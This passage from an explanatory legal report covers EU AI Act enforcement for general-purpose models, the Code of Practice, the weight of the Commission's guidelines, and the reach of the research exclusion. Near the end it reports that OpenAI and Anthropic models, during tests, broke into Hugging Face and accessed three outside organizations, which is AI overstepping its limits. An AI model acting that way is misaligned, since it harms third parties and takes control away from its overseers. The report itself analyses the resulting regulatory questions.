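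The Code also needs some interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published that October, is a whole report on one of the ten commitments in the safety chapter. The commitment requires signatories to decide who in the company is responsible for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The report interprets this requirement using the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the commitment's purpose, then turns the result into an advisory checklist that developers can use.

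### What legal weight do they have?

Neither the guidelines nor the Code binds the EU courts, which could read "systemic risk" differently. But the guidelines do restrict the Commission. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about fines for a heating-pipe cartel, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may not depart from its published guidelines without good reason, because companies are entitled to equal treatment and may have relied on the guidelines. A developer that followed the guidelines would therefore have a strong defense against a fine, even if a court later preferred another reading.

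The Code is voluntary. *Article 55, EU AI Act* lets a developer rely on it to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that the EU has formally requested. Following such a standard creates a presumption of compliance, which is stronger protection than relying on the Code. The same article requires a developer that has not signed the Code to show "alternative adequate means of compliance". That developer has less certainty, because "adequate" has no fixed meaning and the Commission makes the first assessment.

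Breaking a promise also has different consequences in Europe. In California, the developer that promised a 99% filter and used a 97% one violates SB 53 by that fact alone. In Europe, the Commission would have to show that the developer had breached a duty under the Act, such as the duty to mitigate systemic risks. The broken promise would be good evidence of a breach, but the developer could argue that 97% was enough.

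A challenge to the whole definition would probably fail, since a developer that released a model able to guide novices through making a nerve agent could hardly claim to be surprised that the definition covered it. A company outside the Code might have a better chance if the Commission fined it over an unusual risk. For example, millions of people might become lonelier after using its chatbot as a companion, and the Commission might call this a foreseeable negative effect on "society as a whole". Loneliness is not one of the four named risks, and no court has ruled on the phrase "society as a whole". The Commission would still cite *Soros* and argue that the company should have been cautious. It could avoid most of the difficulty by first ordering the company to reduce the risk and fining it only if it refused.

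### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order changes or a withdrawal from the market, and impose fines. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

Legislators had just amended other parts of the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the rules for stand-alone "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The AI Act Service Desk marks no change to Article 51, so the presumption at 10^25 operations still applies. The Commission can itself change this threshold through a procedure that lets the European Parliament and the member states object.

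The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. An open letter to EU leaders, summarized in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), warned that the most demanding duties still rest on companies' own declarations and urged the EU to build the capacity to check them.

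The first dispute concerns incidents from the summer of 2026, when, during tests, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organizations. The AI Office questioned both companies after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Uuk writes that by November the Commission was also asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

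Formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

Neither company could easily argue that "systemic risk" is too vague to cover these incidents, because the Code names both cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act's exclusion for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market is less clear, and legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers what a model does during a test. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

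The text supports both sides. The exclusion is broad, but Article 55 also requires developers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, which would mean little if nothing before release counted. The two could be reconciled if a developer has no duties for an experimental model it never sells, but must manage the risks of developing one that it does put on the market. The exclusion would not help a developer whose model was already on sale in Europe when the incident happened.

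If the Commission fined either company for a model not yet on the market, the company would have a reasonable legal-certainty argument, since it could point to an express exclusion and to lawyers who read it the same way. The Commission would answer that under its 2025 guidelines a model's life begins with its main training run, so a careful company had a year's warning that duties might apply before release.
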